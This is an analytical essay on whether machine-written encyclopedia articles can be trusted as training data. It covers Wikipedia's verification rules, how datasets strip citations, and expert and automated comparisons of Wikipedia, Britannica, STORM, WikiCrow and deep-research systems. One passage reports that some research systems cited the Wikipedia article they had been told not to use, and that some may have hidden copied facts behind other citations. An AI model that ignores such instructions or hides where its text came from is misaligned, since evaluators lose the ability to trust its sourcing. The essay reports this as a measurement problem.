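# What makes machine-written reference works trustworthy enough to train future models on

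## How encyclopedias are checked and how their text reaches a model

Volunteers have written and corrected Wikipedia, the best-known encyclopedia today, in public since 2001, and a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, hosts it. Companies and research groups that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use encyclopedia text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Language models now write encyclopedia articles too, and those articles can go into the same collections. How far anyone should trust these articles as training data depends on who checks each sentence after it appears and how much of that checking is still reflected in the text that reaches a model.

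### Wikipedia's rules about sources

Almost anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, and most changes go live immediately. Checking happens afterwards and relies on three content policies.

Wikipedia's central content policy is verifiability, which requires everything in an article to be attributable to a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain of a fact has to wait until such a source has published it. Not every sentence needs a footnote, but quotations do, as do claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge and contentious material about people who are alive or recently dead. The burden of proof falls on whoever adds or restores the text, so an editor may delete an unsourced claim without showing that it is false. A cited source must "directly support" the sentence, which means that the information appears in it explicitly.

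The second policy, no original research, covers a case that the first misses. It forbids editors from combining true statements from two good sources into a conclusion that neither source contains, because the conclusion would be the editor's own even if every part had a footnote. Under the third policy, neutral point of view, an article should give each view found in reliable sources space roughly in proportion to its prominence, and should name who holds which view where sources disagree.

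Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires statements to be supported by reliable sources, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. The policy once included the phrase "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth", and *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay on Wikipedia, acknowledges that incorrect information has got in simply because a reliable source had published it first. Readers who lack the expertise to judge a statement can at least look at its source, so the policy depends heavily on which sources count as reliable.

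Wikipedia editors constantly argue about which sources are reliable, and they index the results in a list called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The ratings are based on past discussions, including formal requests for comment (open consultations in which any editor can take part), and the instructions refer anyone in doubt to those discussions. A rating can apply only to a certain period or topic. Wikipedia's article *Perennial sources list* gives *Newsweek* after 2013 as marginally reliable, and the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. The lowest-rated sources are deprecated, which means editors should almost never cite them. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, the software may warn a registered user who tries to cite one, and may automatically revert (undo) the edit if the user has no account. The same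 page describes blacklisting as a separate mechanism, used mostly against link spam, in which the software refuses the link altogether.

One source that editors may not cite is Wikipedia. Wikipedia's verifiability policy also rules out websites that mirror it and publications that rely on it. Otherwise an error could leave Wikipedia, turn up somewhere else and come back as its own confirmation. (A language model that learned from Wikipedia and then writes an article is not a mirror in the policy's sense, but the worry is the same.)

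### One disputed sentence

Suppose someone adds this sentence, without a footnote, to an article about a small-town bridge: "It was the first concrete bridge in the country."

The software saves the new version in the page history, a public record of each version, the account that made it and the time. Within seconds, a bot checks the edit. The best-known one on the English Wikipedia, ClueBot NG, scores new edits for signs of vandalism and reverts the worst. It is good at catching insults and blanked pages, but the bridge sentence is polite and grammatical, so the bot leaves it in place.

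Some time later, a reader who knows about bridges adds a "citation needed" tag. The first editor responds with a link to the town's tourism website. A second editor opens the link and finds only the phrase "one of the first" there, so the citation does not support the sentence. Under the policy, the second editor can either tag the sentence "failed verification" or delete it, and deletes it. The first editor puts the sentence back, and the second reverts the change. If this continues, they are in an edit war, and an editor who makes more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours can normally expect a temporary block.

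The editors then take the dispute to the talk page, the public discussion page attached to the article. One cites an engineering history that describes an earlier bridge in another county, and another cites an old newspaper that called this one the first. They can ask at a noticeboard which source is better for this claim. If they still disagree, they can open a request for comment, which typically runs for about a month and brings in editors with no stake in the dispute. An uninvolved editor then sums up the result. During the dispute, an administrator may temporarily protect the page so that only established accounts, or only administrators, can change it.

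The article might end up reading, "A local newspaper called it the first concrete bridge in the country, but engineering historians date an earlier one to 1901," with two footnotes. The old wording is still in the page history and the argument on the talk page or in its archive, where the next person who wants to restore "the first" can find it.

Catching the error depended on someone who knew about bridges reading the article and a second person clicking the link. In an article that few people read, the sentence could pass the bot and go unnoticed. In the weeks before the dispute ended, the page carried the wrong claim, sometimes with a warning beside it. Anyone who copied the article then got whichever version was up that day.

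### Approval before publication

The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which dates from 1768, does most of its checking before publication. Paid editors commission articles, often from named specialists, and staff review the text. A reader who doubts a sentence can often find out who is responsible for the article, which is some help. But individual sentences usually have no footnotes, and the reader sees little of any argument the editors had about them.

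Nupedia tried to get expert approval without paying the experts. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started it in 2000 as a free online encyclopedia written by volunteer experts, and each article had to pass a seven-step review before publication. By the time it closed in 2003, it had finished about two dozen articles. Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project to supply Nupedia with drafts, and soon overtook it. Nupedia lacked reviewing capacity far more than it lacked willing writers. For machine-written reference works, that is probably a more useful lesson than the usual one, that openness beat expertise. A language model can produce drafts at almost no cost, but this does not by itself add any reviewing capacity.

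### How a program writes an article

The best-documented example is STORM, a system built at Stanford University and described in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). It starts with only a topic and works roughly as follows.

1. **Finding angles.** The program asks a language model for related topics, fetches the tables of contents of the Wikipedia articles on them, and has the model propose five perspectives from which to research the new topic. A sixth perspective covers the basic facts. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, an event planner would ask about transport and budget where a layperson would ask what happened.
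2. **Interviewing and searching.** For each perspective the program simulates a conversation of up to five rounds between a "Wikipedia writer", who asks questions, and a "topic expert", who answers them. A language model plays both. Before each answer the program breaks the question into search queries, runs them, throws out results that fail a filter based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, and has the model compose the answer from the rest.
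3. **Outlining.** The model drafts an outline from the title alone, then revises it in the light of the interviews.
4. **Drafting with citations.** For each section the program picks out the collected sources closest in meaning to the section's headings, and the model (GPT-4, in the published results) writes the section from them with citations. The program drafts the sections in parallel, so it then has the model delete repetition and write a summary for the top.

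STORM collected about 100 different sources per article with the interviews, compared with about 40 when the model had to list all its questions in advance. Much of its design borrows from Wikipedia. The perspectives come from the structure of existing articles, and the source filter comes from a guideline that volunteers worked out over years of debate.

The list has no step that compares the finished sentences with their sources. Shao and colleagues describe human writing as pre-writing, drafting and revising, and STORM does only the first two. They made the comparison afterwards, as a measurement, using a small language model, Mistral 7B-Instruct. It classified 84.83% of the sentences as supported by the passages they cited, leaving about one in seven unsupported. These figures are best treated as estimates because they rest on one small model's classifications. The researchers found that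 most of the failures were improper inferences and inaccurate paraphrases rather than inventions. The bridge sentence that cited a tourism website was one of these. Such errors are harder to catch than inventions because the source exists and is on the right subject.

Shao and colleagues also recruited ten experienced Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits, to compare STORM's articles with those of a simpler system that also searched the web and worked from an outline. Two editors compared the articles on each of 20 topics, and they preferred STORM's in 26 of the 40 comparisons, mostly for its organization and coverage. The systems scored about the same on verifiability, at 3.80 and 3.85 out of 7, so STORM's extra research had made its articles broader but no easier to verify. When editors preferred the simpler system's article, they often criticized STORM's for connecting facts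 that no source connected, which the rule against original research forbids. Seven of the ten also found STORM's tone "emotional" or "unneutral", apparently because it had carried over from the web pages. All ten still thought that STORM could help them prepare an article. The study used 2023 models, and newer ones may well paraphrase more carefully, but STORM's design lacks a revision step, and a better model would not add one.

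The researchers who built STORM kept its articles off the live web. Grokipedia, by contrast, is a public encyclopedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in October 2025 with articles from its language model, Grok. Some of the early articles were adapted from Wikipedia and labeled as such, while Grok wrote others from scratch. The articles list references, and readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them. xAI has not published anything comparable to the STORM paper, so outsiders do not know how Grok finds and filters its sources, or whether any step checks a sentence against its footnote before publication.

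### Taking a snapshot and cleaning it

Whoever wrote an encyclopedia article, developers start by copying it to get it into a model. Wikipedia makes this easy by releasing a compressed file of all its content, called a dump, twice a month. NVIDIA's documentation page *Wikipedia* describes how to turn a dump into training text: the developer finds the address of the dump for the wanted language and date, downloads it, splits it into articles, strips the markup and saves the plain text. The copy is a snapshot of each page as it stood on one day.

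The stripping is where most of the checking disappears. A well-documented recent case is Penedo's *FineWiki* (2025), a dataset from the company Hugging Face that covers Wikipedia in 325 languages as of August 2025, with about 6.6 million pages in English. Penedo took care to keep things that earlier datasets had lost, such as tables and mathematics. The documentation is just as clear about what he took out:

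- **Footnotes.** He removed the sections headed "References", "Notes", "External links" and the like, with the aim of dropping citations without harming the main body.
- **Warning banners.** He filtered out message boxes, along with navigation menus and categories. These are the boxes in which editors put notices such as "This article needs additional citations for verification".
- **Talk pages.** He downloaded only the part of Wikipedia that contains articles, so the discussions were never in the dataset.
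- **Page histories.** Each page appears in a single version. Its revision number and the date of its last change are there, but in separate data fields, outside the text.

The documentation doesn't cover inline tags like "citation needed". It does list another field with the page's original markup, where available, which would still include footnotes and tags. A developer who wanted a model to see them could start from that field, but the clean text field is meant for reading and training.

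Penedo's choices were ordinary ones. Wikimedia describes the same removal of reference sections in the card for its own older Wikipedia dataset, and Wikimedia Enterprise (2025), the foundation's commercial data service, also left references out of a machine-learning dataset it released that April. Wikimedia Enterprise now complains that most people who build training collections flatten Wikipedia into prose and so lose the citations that "connect knowledge to its source", as well as the record of who made each revision and when. It offers a free structured version that keeps all of this. *wikimedia_filtered*, part of a collection of openly licensed text called the Common Pile, is a partial exception because it draws on March 2025 dumps that include talk pages. However, it uses only the latest version of each page, so a model can learn from the argument about a sentence but not from the edits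 that the argument was about.

Cleaning removes long reference lists because they are poor material for learning to write prose, and menus repeated on a million pages are worse. It can also remove warnings about the text it keeps. If the snapshot of the bridge article was taken after the dispute, the final wording survives mostly intact, because the sentence itself attributes the claim ("A local newspaper called it...") and cleaning removes only the footnotes. If the snapshot was taken a month earlier, when the bare claim stood under a banner asking for better sources, cleaning removes the banner and keeps the claim. The claim then looks the same as the sentences around it that editors had checked.

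### Removing copies and setting weights

Encyclopedia text is a small part of a pretraining collection. Most of the rest comes from web crawls, which contain many copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports starting deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across documents. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies. This is sensible, but that document may not have the latest text. A neglected mirror site crawled in December may hold an older version of an article than the original site crawled in November.

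Having removed repetition, developers then put some back on purpose. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each source a weight, the share of training that comes from it. The weight fixes how many times the model goes through the source:

passes = (weight × total training tokens) ÷ tokens in the source

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, 3% of them from Wikipedia. Wikipedia held 3 billion tokens, so these figures imply 3 passes through it. The paper gives 3.4, presumably from unrounded figures. The filtered web crawl held 410 billion tokens and supplied 60% of the training tokens, or 0.44 passes. An average Wikipedia token was therefore used nearly eight times as often as an average web token. OpenAI chose these weights to favor the sources it thought better.

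That was in 2020, and the fullest accounts of current practice come from the makers of open models, who publish what they trained on. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source of training data for Soofi S, a German-funded model that they trained between March and May 2026. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose makers saved a large amount of Wikipedia text for the last stage of pretraining. The data list in *OPEN-1B* (2026), by contrast, has no separate encyclopedia.

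| Source | Encyclopedia text | Share | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (GPT-3) | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 passes |
| *Apertus* | "Clean Wikipedia", 33 billion tokens | about 2% of the last stage, if all of it was used | concentrated at the end |
| *Olmo 3* | Wikipedia and Wikibooks, 2.5 billion tokens used out of 3.7 billion | 0.04% | less than one pass |
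| Droste and colleagues (Soofi S) | English *FineWiki*, 10 billion tokens | 0.2% of the first phase, 0.3% of the second | set to 5 passes, then 2 |
| *OPEN-1B* | whatever its web crawls contain | no separate share | no document twice |

Encyclopedias' shares of the training text have mostly shrunk since GPT-3, largely because the rest of the text has grown. The amount of repetition varies a lot, and there is no settled view of how much weight an encyclopedia should get. The first phase of Soofi S's training used only about 87% of the planned text and the second used slightly more than planned, so the model went through the English Wikipedia roughly six times in all. Two of those passes came in the second phase, when training makes progressively smaller adjustments to the model. Droste and colleagues saved their best text for that phase because they think a model consolidates it most effectively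 then.

Their list also includes a collection from NVIDIA that mixes what they call "Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content", produced by a language model, with artificial mathematics and competition problems. They set that collection to five passes as well, and it made up 5.9% of the first phase, some 27 times the share of the English Wikipedia. They do not say how much of it is encyclopedic. Still, machine-written reference text is already an ordinary part of pretraining data.

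A reader who doubts the sentence about the bridge can open the footnote, read the talk page, or come back in a month and find it corrected. A trained model has only its numerical parameters, which training adjusted to fit the snapshot and which don't change when somebody fixes the article. *Olmo 3* came out in November 2025 with a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, so two and a half years of corrections could have reached it only through other sources, such as its web crawls, which run to the end of 2024. Soofi S used pages from August 2025 and began training the following March. A chatbot with a search tool can look up the live article, but without search it relies on what it learned from the snapshot until its developers train it on a newer one.

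## Expert comparisons with Britannica and with machine-written articles

A model trained on a snapshot of an encyclopedia learns from any errors in it. The most direct way to count those errors is to have subject experts mark them in finished articles. Researchers usually ask the experts to grade two reference works side by side, because a figure such as four errors per article is hard to interpret without knowing how many the same reviewer would find in another work.

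### *Nature*'s 42 topics

The best-known comparison is still a news survey that the journal *Nature* published in December 2005 without peer review. Its news staff chose topics from across the sciences, took the entries on each from the websites of Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and sent 50 pairs to specialists without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from. The staff asked the specialists to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, then counted the problems reported in the 42 usable reviews they received.

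The counts were 162 for Wikipedia and 123 for Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight of these were serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept, with four in each encyclopedia. The worst entry was Wikipedia's on Dmitry Mendeleev, the chemist behind the periodic table. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about Mendeleev, found 19 errors in it and 8 in Britannica's. Some were small, such as Wikipedia calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th, but Wikipedia also misdescribed how his work related to John Dalton's.

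The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, soon broke down the results by topic. Its article *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) reported that Britannica had fewer errors on 22 topics and Wikipedia on 10, with 10 draws. Four Wikipedia entries and two Britannica entries had no errors. Several people doubted that the blinding had worked, since a reader could probably tell the two encyclopedias apart from the text. This seems likely, and several reviewers called the Wikipedia entry they read badly structured and confusing. A specialist who guessed the source correctly and distrusted Wikipedia might have judged its entry more harshly.

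### Britannica's objections

Encyclopædia Britannica took three months to answer in public. Its 20-page open letter, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), called for a full retraction. *Nature* (2006) refused the next day and later replied to the complaints one by one. The complaints vary a great deal in quality.

Britannica's complaint about the headline is weak. *Nature* wrote that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, and the company pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Both are fair descriptions of four errors in Wikipedia against three in Britannica, and the article gave the numbers.

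Britannica had a stronger case when it objected to the texts the reviewers saw. The entries on Dolly the cloned sheep, Stephen Wolfram and Bjørn Lomborg came from old editions of its yearbook, whose authors have more freedom to express opinions, and the text on ethanol came at least partly from an encyclopedia for students. *Nature* replied that it had set out to compare websites, and that a search on Britannica's site brought up these pages alongside the rest. This is a good defense if the comparison was meant to show what a reader would have found in 2005, but a poor one if it was meant to show how well Britannica's editors check the encyclopedia itself. The two sides never agreed on whether one comment about ethanol referred to any Britannica text.

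Britannica was right about lipids. Its article ran to 6,000 words, but the reviewer received only the 350-word introduction and objected that it left out saturated and unsaturated fats. *Nature* said it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and had taken care not to count omissions that were reasonable in a summary, but it did count the missing fats. For the aldol reaction, a standard reaction in organic chemistry, *Nature*'s staff had joined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking phrase of their own. *Nature* conceded that this might have confused the reviewer, but said that two of the four inaccuracies were factual errors unrelated to the joining.

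Many of the other disputed points were matters of taste. One reviewer wanted a chemical equation in the entry on the Haber process, where Britannica thought a description in words was enough. Another wanted more of Paul Dirac's physics in an 825-word article for general readers. *Nature* had asked reviewers to report critical omissions, so these comments were allowed, but neither seems to identify an inaccuracy.

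The most serious charge was that nobody had checked the reviewers, and *Nature* admitted it. One reviewer had "corrected" Britannica's spelling of the Italian town Crotone, which is the standard modern one, to Crotona. Wikipedia may also have been wrongly faulted. Britannica defended its description of Mendeleev as the 17th child by saying that scholars disagree over whether he was the 13th or the 14th surviving child. If so, Wikipedia's "14th" was not clearly an error either.

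*Nature* was only half right to argue that such mistakes would average out because the reviewers did not know whose text they were reading. Groundless complaints spread evenly over both encyclopedias don't change the difference between the error counts, but they make the works look more alike than they are. If reviewers made 40 such complaints about each encyclopedia, removing them would leave 122 real errors in Wikipedia and 83 in Britannica, and the ratio would rise from 1.3 to about 1.5.

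Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors attributed to it. Even if all its objections were right and all 162 errors attributed to Wikipedia were real, Wikipedia would have had at most about 2.6 times as many errors as Britannica. The true ratio is probably well below that, since nobody had the same incentive to contest Wikipedia's errors.

*Nature* would not release the original reviews, which would have allowed a recount, because almost all the reviewers wanted to stay anonymous. Its staff had also dropped some comments that they thought too minor or too specialized. The same news team had paired the articles, so this step was not blind, even though the sources were hidden from the reviewers. These choices were reasonable for a news story, but they mean that nobody outside the journal can reproduce the counts.

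### What 42 pairs can support

Suppose, though, that every count was right. Forty-two topics is still a small sample, and a simple calculation shows how much chance could have moved the result. It treats each error as an independent event:

ratio = 162 ÷ 123 ≈ 1.32

95% interval = 1.32 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/162 + 1/123)) ≈ 1.04 to 1.67

So on topics like these, Wikipedia might have had anything from 4% to 67% more errors than Britannica.

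Errors cluster in particular articles, however, so they are not independent. Leaving out just the Mendeleev entries reduces the totals to 143 and 115. The ratio falls to 1.24, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.59, which includes 1, the ratio for no difference. Reagle (2005), in *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, also noticed that the two encyclopedias tended to have many errors on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.574. Either some topics are hard to write about or some reviewers are picky. Clustering widens the interval, although having one reviewer read both entries on a topic partly offsets this.

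The topic-by-topic tally supports much the same conclusion. If the encyclopedias were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Britannica was probably somewhat more accurate on these subjects in 2005, but the evidence even for that is borderline.

There is hardly any evidence on which encyclopedia has more serious errors. Wikipedia and Britannica had four each, and with such small numbers an exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from about a fifth as many in Wikipedia as in Britannica to about five times as many. This uncertainty matters because a wrong account of an important concept presumably does more harm in training data than a wrong birth order.

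The scores also went out of date quickly. Wikipedia editors began fixing the listed errors on 22 December, the day *Nature* released the data. The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006) records that they reported the last one corrected on 25 January, 34 days later. Britannica corrected the errors it accepted, and its spokesman said it had already known about some of them. A snapshot of Wikipedia from that February should therefore have contained few of the 162 errors, but Wikipedia's other science articles, which no specialist had graded, would have been about as good as before.

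### Other languages and political slant

In 2012 the e-learning company Epic and researchers at Oxford University ran a pilot study for the Wikimedia Foundation, in which academics compared Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish and Arabic with articles from other online encyclopedias. Wikipedia did well on accuracy and references, but the sample was tiny, and the researchers warned against generalizing from it.

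Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School used a much larger sample to look for slant instead of error. They took nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica, and counted phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted on average and leaned further toward the Democrats. They were also longer, and the two encyclopedias hardly differed in slant per word. The gap was smaller for articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised more often. An article can be slanted even if every sentence in it is accurate, so a reviewer who only counts errors would miss the slant.

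### WikiCrow's gene articles

In 2024 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, used a similar design to compare Wikipedia with WikiCrow, a program that writes encyclopedia articles about human genes (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*). For each gene, WikiCrow sends four requests, on topics such as structure and clinical significance, to a second program that searches scientific papers. The second program uses a language model to summarize each promising passage and score its relevance, and can follow citations to further papers. It then writes a section from the best summaries. Finally, GPT-4-Turbo writes an overview. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

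The researchers had experts grade individual statements instead of whole articles. They drew 500 statements from Wikipedia's articles on 240 genes, had WikiCrow write about the same genes, and matched each Wikipedia statement with a random statement from WikiCrow's article on the same gene. To hide where each statement came from, they removed the formatting and replaced every reference with a random number in the same style. Four experts, paid at least $10 a statement, then judged whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited literature supported it. The analysis used 375 of their gradings.

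| Statements that were | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| uncited | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Some gradings were "not applicable", for example because the source was inaccessible. The percentages imply about 170 usable gradings for each encyclopedia. With samples of that size, a simple 95% interval for the gap in the share of unsupported statements runs from about 3 to 20 percentage points. The graders were also not very consistent, agreeing on 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded.

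Skarlinski and colleagues then sorted the unsupported statements by type. WikiCrow had 12 reasoning errors and Wikipedia had 26. These were statements that contradicted their sources, stretched them too far or had no support in them. WikiCrow had 10 attribution errors and Wikipedia had 16, a difference that chance could easily explain. In these cases, the right source was probably elsewhere in the article or the citation was too broad. The researchers did this sorting themselves, and WikiCrow is their own system, so the results deserve less weight than the blinded grades.

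These results all measure whether the cited sources support the text, which is different from whether the text is true. If a Wikipedia editor who knows the field writes a correct sentence but cites the wrong paper, the sentence counts as unsupported.

The result also depends on how the researchers divided the text into statements. A statement failed if any sentence in it failed, so longer statements were more likely to fail. Skarlinski and colleagues took Wikipedia's statements from its paragraphs and split WikiCrow's text at each list of references or paragraph break. If that made Wikipedia's statements longer on average, the rule put Wikipedia at a disadvantage. An earlier FutureHouse evaluation, which used only single sentences with one source, found lower rates of unsupported statements for both Wikipedia and WikiCrow.

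Bayer's review of the paper in the Signpost, *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)" than human*, pointed out that the grading rules were looser than Wikipedia's own. Graders could pass a statement that its source did not support if a biology undergraduate would know it anyway. This probably raised the scores of both encyclopedias, but it could explain the gap between them only if WikiCrow wrote more of these general statements. Bayer still found the result remarkable. Bayer also noticed that FutureHouse's website listed 235 articles instead of 240, and that some seemed to have no Wikipedia counterpart.

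I think it matters more that the articles WikiCrow beat were Wikipedia's gene articles. Bayer mentions that the volunteer group that once looked after them is inactive. Beating neglected articles is still useful, especially since they go into snapshots with the rest, but it doesn't show that WikiCrow would beat Wikipedia's articles on, say, the French Revolution.

The graders also didn't see the genes for which a program like this would be most useful. The sample came from the 3,639 genes that already had more than a stub, Wikipedia's term for a very short article. Another 15,616 had a stub or no article. According to Bayer, an earlier version of WikiCrow drafted articles on all of them in a few days. Some of those genes may have less literature about them, and they have no full human-written articles to compare with the drafts.

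At that scale, even errors too rare to appear in a sample add up. Even if the graders had found no dangerous errors in WikiCrow's 171 statements, the true rate could have been as high as 1.7%. If each article contained 20 statements (a made-up but plausible number), the 15,616 drafts would contain over 300,000 statements, and a rate of 1.7% would mean more than 5,000 dangerous errors.

### The Wiki Live Challenge

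WikiCrow is old by the standards of the field, and it covered one narrow subject. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven more general systems, most of them commercial "deep research" tools that search the web in many steps and write a long report. The researchers started with Wikipedia articles created between March and December 2025, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They kept the 304 that had become Good Articles, a rating for articles that another editor has reviewed and found to meet six criteria, and chose 100 with many references and a complex structure. They call these articles "expert-level", though the reviewing editor is a volunteer who need not be an expert on the subject.

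No specialist graded the results. Google's model Gemini-2.5-pro judged writing quality by comparing each machine-written article with the Wikipedia article on 39 criteria, and it had to pick a winner on each. It agreed with human annotators on 84% of 390 test judgments, where guessing would have matched about half. That is decent agreement, but model graders have weaknesses, and some of the systems this one judged were also Google's.

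To assess factual accuracy and coverage, a smaller Gemini model split the articles into single claims. It checked how many of the Wikipedia article's facts also appeared in the machine-written one, how many statements were supported by the pages they cited, and how many contradicted Wikipedia. The table gives percentages for the nine systems with complete results.

| System | Writing criteria won | Wikipedia's facts covered | Supported by cited page | Contradicting Wikipedia | Citing the target article |
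|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 58 | 29 | 67 | 8 | 23 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 54 | 21 | 68 | 10 | under 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research | 35 | 31 | 42 | 8 | 15 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31 | 25 | 57 | 9 | under 1 |
| Grok Deep Search | 28 | 21 | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27 | 29 | 28 | 8 | 34 |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 25 | 22 | 61 | 10 | 5 |
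| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 1 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 19 | 23 | 37 | 10 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial gap between these systems and Wikipedia's human authors. That is true of the facts, where no system covered even a third of what the Wikipedia article contained, but no longer true of the writing of the best two systems, which won more than half of the comparisons. In the article on parasitic ants, for example, every system gave the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts. Low coverage does not show that an article is inaccurate, since one that chose different facts and got them all right would also score badly.

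The contradictions are more worrying, because even the best system contradicted Wikipedia in about one statement in 13. Some of those may be Wikipedia's mistakes, given the errors on *Nature*'s list, but probably not most of them. The results for LangChain with GPT-4.1 are odd, because only 3% of its statements contradicted their own sources, the lowest rate of any system, while 25% contradicted Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues suggest that it followed its sources and that some of them were wrong. But it cited very little, so the errors may equally have been in sentences without a source.

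Results also varied widely by subject. On average, the systems won fewer than 20% of the writing comparisons in history and mathematics, but more than 40% in the natural sciences and in philosophy and religion. The *Nature* study covered only scientific topics and the WikiCrow study only genes, so their scores may be a poor guide to articles on other subjects.

The last column shows how often each system's statements cited the Wikipedia article it was supposed to match. The systems had been told not to look at Wikipedia, but Perplexity's cited the article in a third of its statements and Google's newer one in almost a quarter. Wang and colleagues removed those statements before measuring coverage, and they argue that access to the article didn't guarantee a good score, since Perplexity's writing was still poor. But the three systems that cited the article most also covered more of its facts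 and contradicted it less than the others did. The filter would not catch a system that took a fact from the article and cited another page for it, so some of the agreement with Wikipedia in these scores is probably copying.

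## Checking sentences against the sources they cite

The best systems in the *Wiki Live Challenge* left about a third of their statements unsupported by the pages they cited. An unsupported statement can still be true, and a citation can be wrong in more than one way.

A sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1904", with a footnote to a county history, can be checked in three ways. A checker can find out in a minute whether the county history exists by searching a library catalog. Checking whether the book supports the sentence takes longer, because somebody has to get the book and see whether it gives 1904. Checking whether the bridge really opened in 1904 may require a newspaper from that year, since the county history could have the date wrong.

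The answers often differ. The book may exist but never mention the opening, and 1904 may still be correct because the writer learned it somewhere else. Or the book may give 1904 and be wrong.

For training, a sentence's truth ultimately matters more than its citation. Developers usually strip out the footnotes, so a wrong footnote on a correct sentence does a model no harm. But nobody can check the truth of millions of sentences directly. A person with an hour to spare can check whether cited sources support the sentences, which is the nearest practical test. Without that support, the reader has a plausible sentence and no quick way to tell whether it is right.

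### Wiki Education's audit

The nonprofit Wiki Education runs programs in which students and other newcomers write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In January 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* described a review of all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Staff ran the articles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, and none from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 by hand.

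Only 7% of the articles (about a dozen) cited invented sources, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

The two-thirds figure has become the famous one, and it is the less informative of the two. Wiki Education does not define how many bad sentences made an article fail. If one was enough, quite ordinary carelessness could produce the result. In an article with ten cited sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is

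1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

which is close to two-thirds. No ordinary rate of carelessness would make nearly every cited sentence fail, so that finding is much more damning, though Wiki Education gives no exact count for it.

Cleaning up the articles probably took Wiki Education's staff far longer than the participants had spent writing them. The staff moved recent articles back to drafting pages, cut others down to stubs, and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors canceled several of those proposals, even though Wiki Education considered the articles fully hallucinated. Most of the text Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable on a quick read.

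Starting in the fall of 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailed anyone whose text it flagged. Participants triggered 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year. Of these, 314 were for live articles, and most of the rest were for early exercises. About 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, while staff had expected 25% based on the earlier trend.

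Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that Pangram flags just over 10% of student work, down from a peak in the spring of 2025. Staff treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. They remove the flagged text from the live article and ask the person who added it to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. If the person can do this, the text may go back, even if a machine wrote it. Some of the decline in flags may only mean that participants have become better at avoiding detection. Wiki Education admits that it has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and tools for disguising such text are improving.

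### How often human writers fail the same test

The audit's main weakness is that staff checked only the flagged articles. New editors often cite badly even without a chatbot, so separating the language model's effect from the beginner's requires checking unflagged articles from the same courses in the same way. Wiki Education's claim that a flag is correlated with failing verification also requires that comparison.

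In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split the sentences of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into single facts and looked for each fact in the web pages its sentence cited. The cited pages did not support 26.5% of the facts in the articles' body text. Introductions usually have no footnotes because they are supposed to summarize the body, so the researchers checked those facts against the body instead and found no support for 19.3% of them. Birth and death dates were common examples.

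A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, did nearly all of this labeling. It agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study covered only sources that anyone can open online, so where a sentence cited both a web page and a printed book, the missing fact may have been in the book. But a sentence with three facts fails if any one of them does, so the failure rate for whole sentences would be higher than 26.5%.

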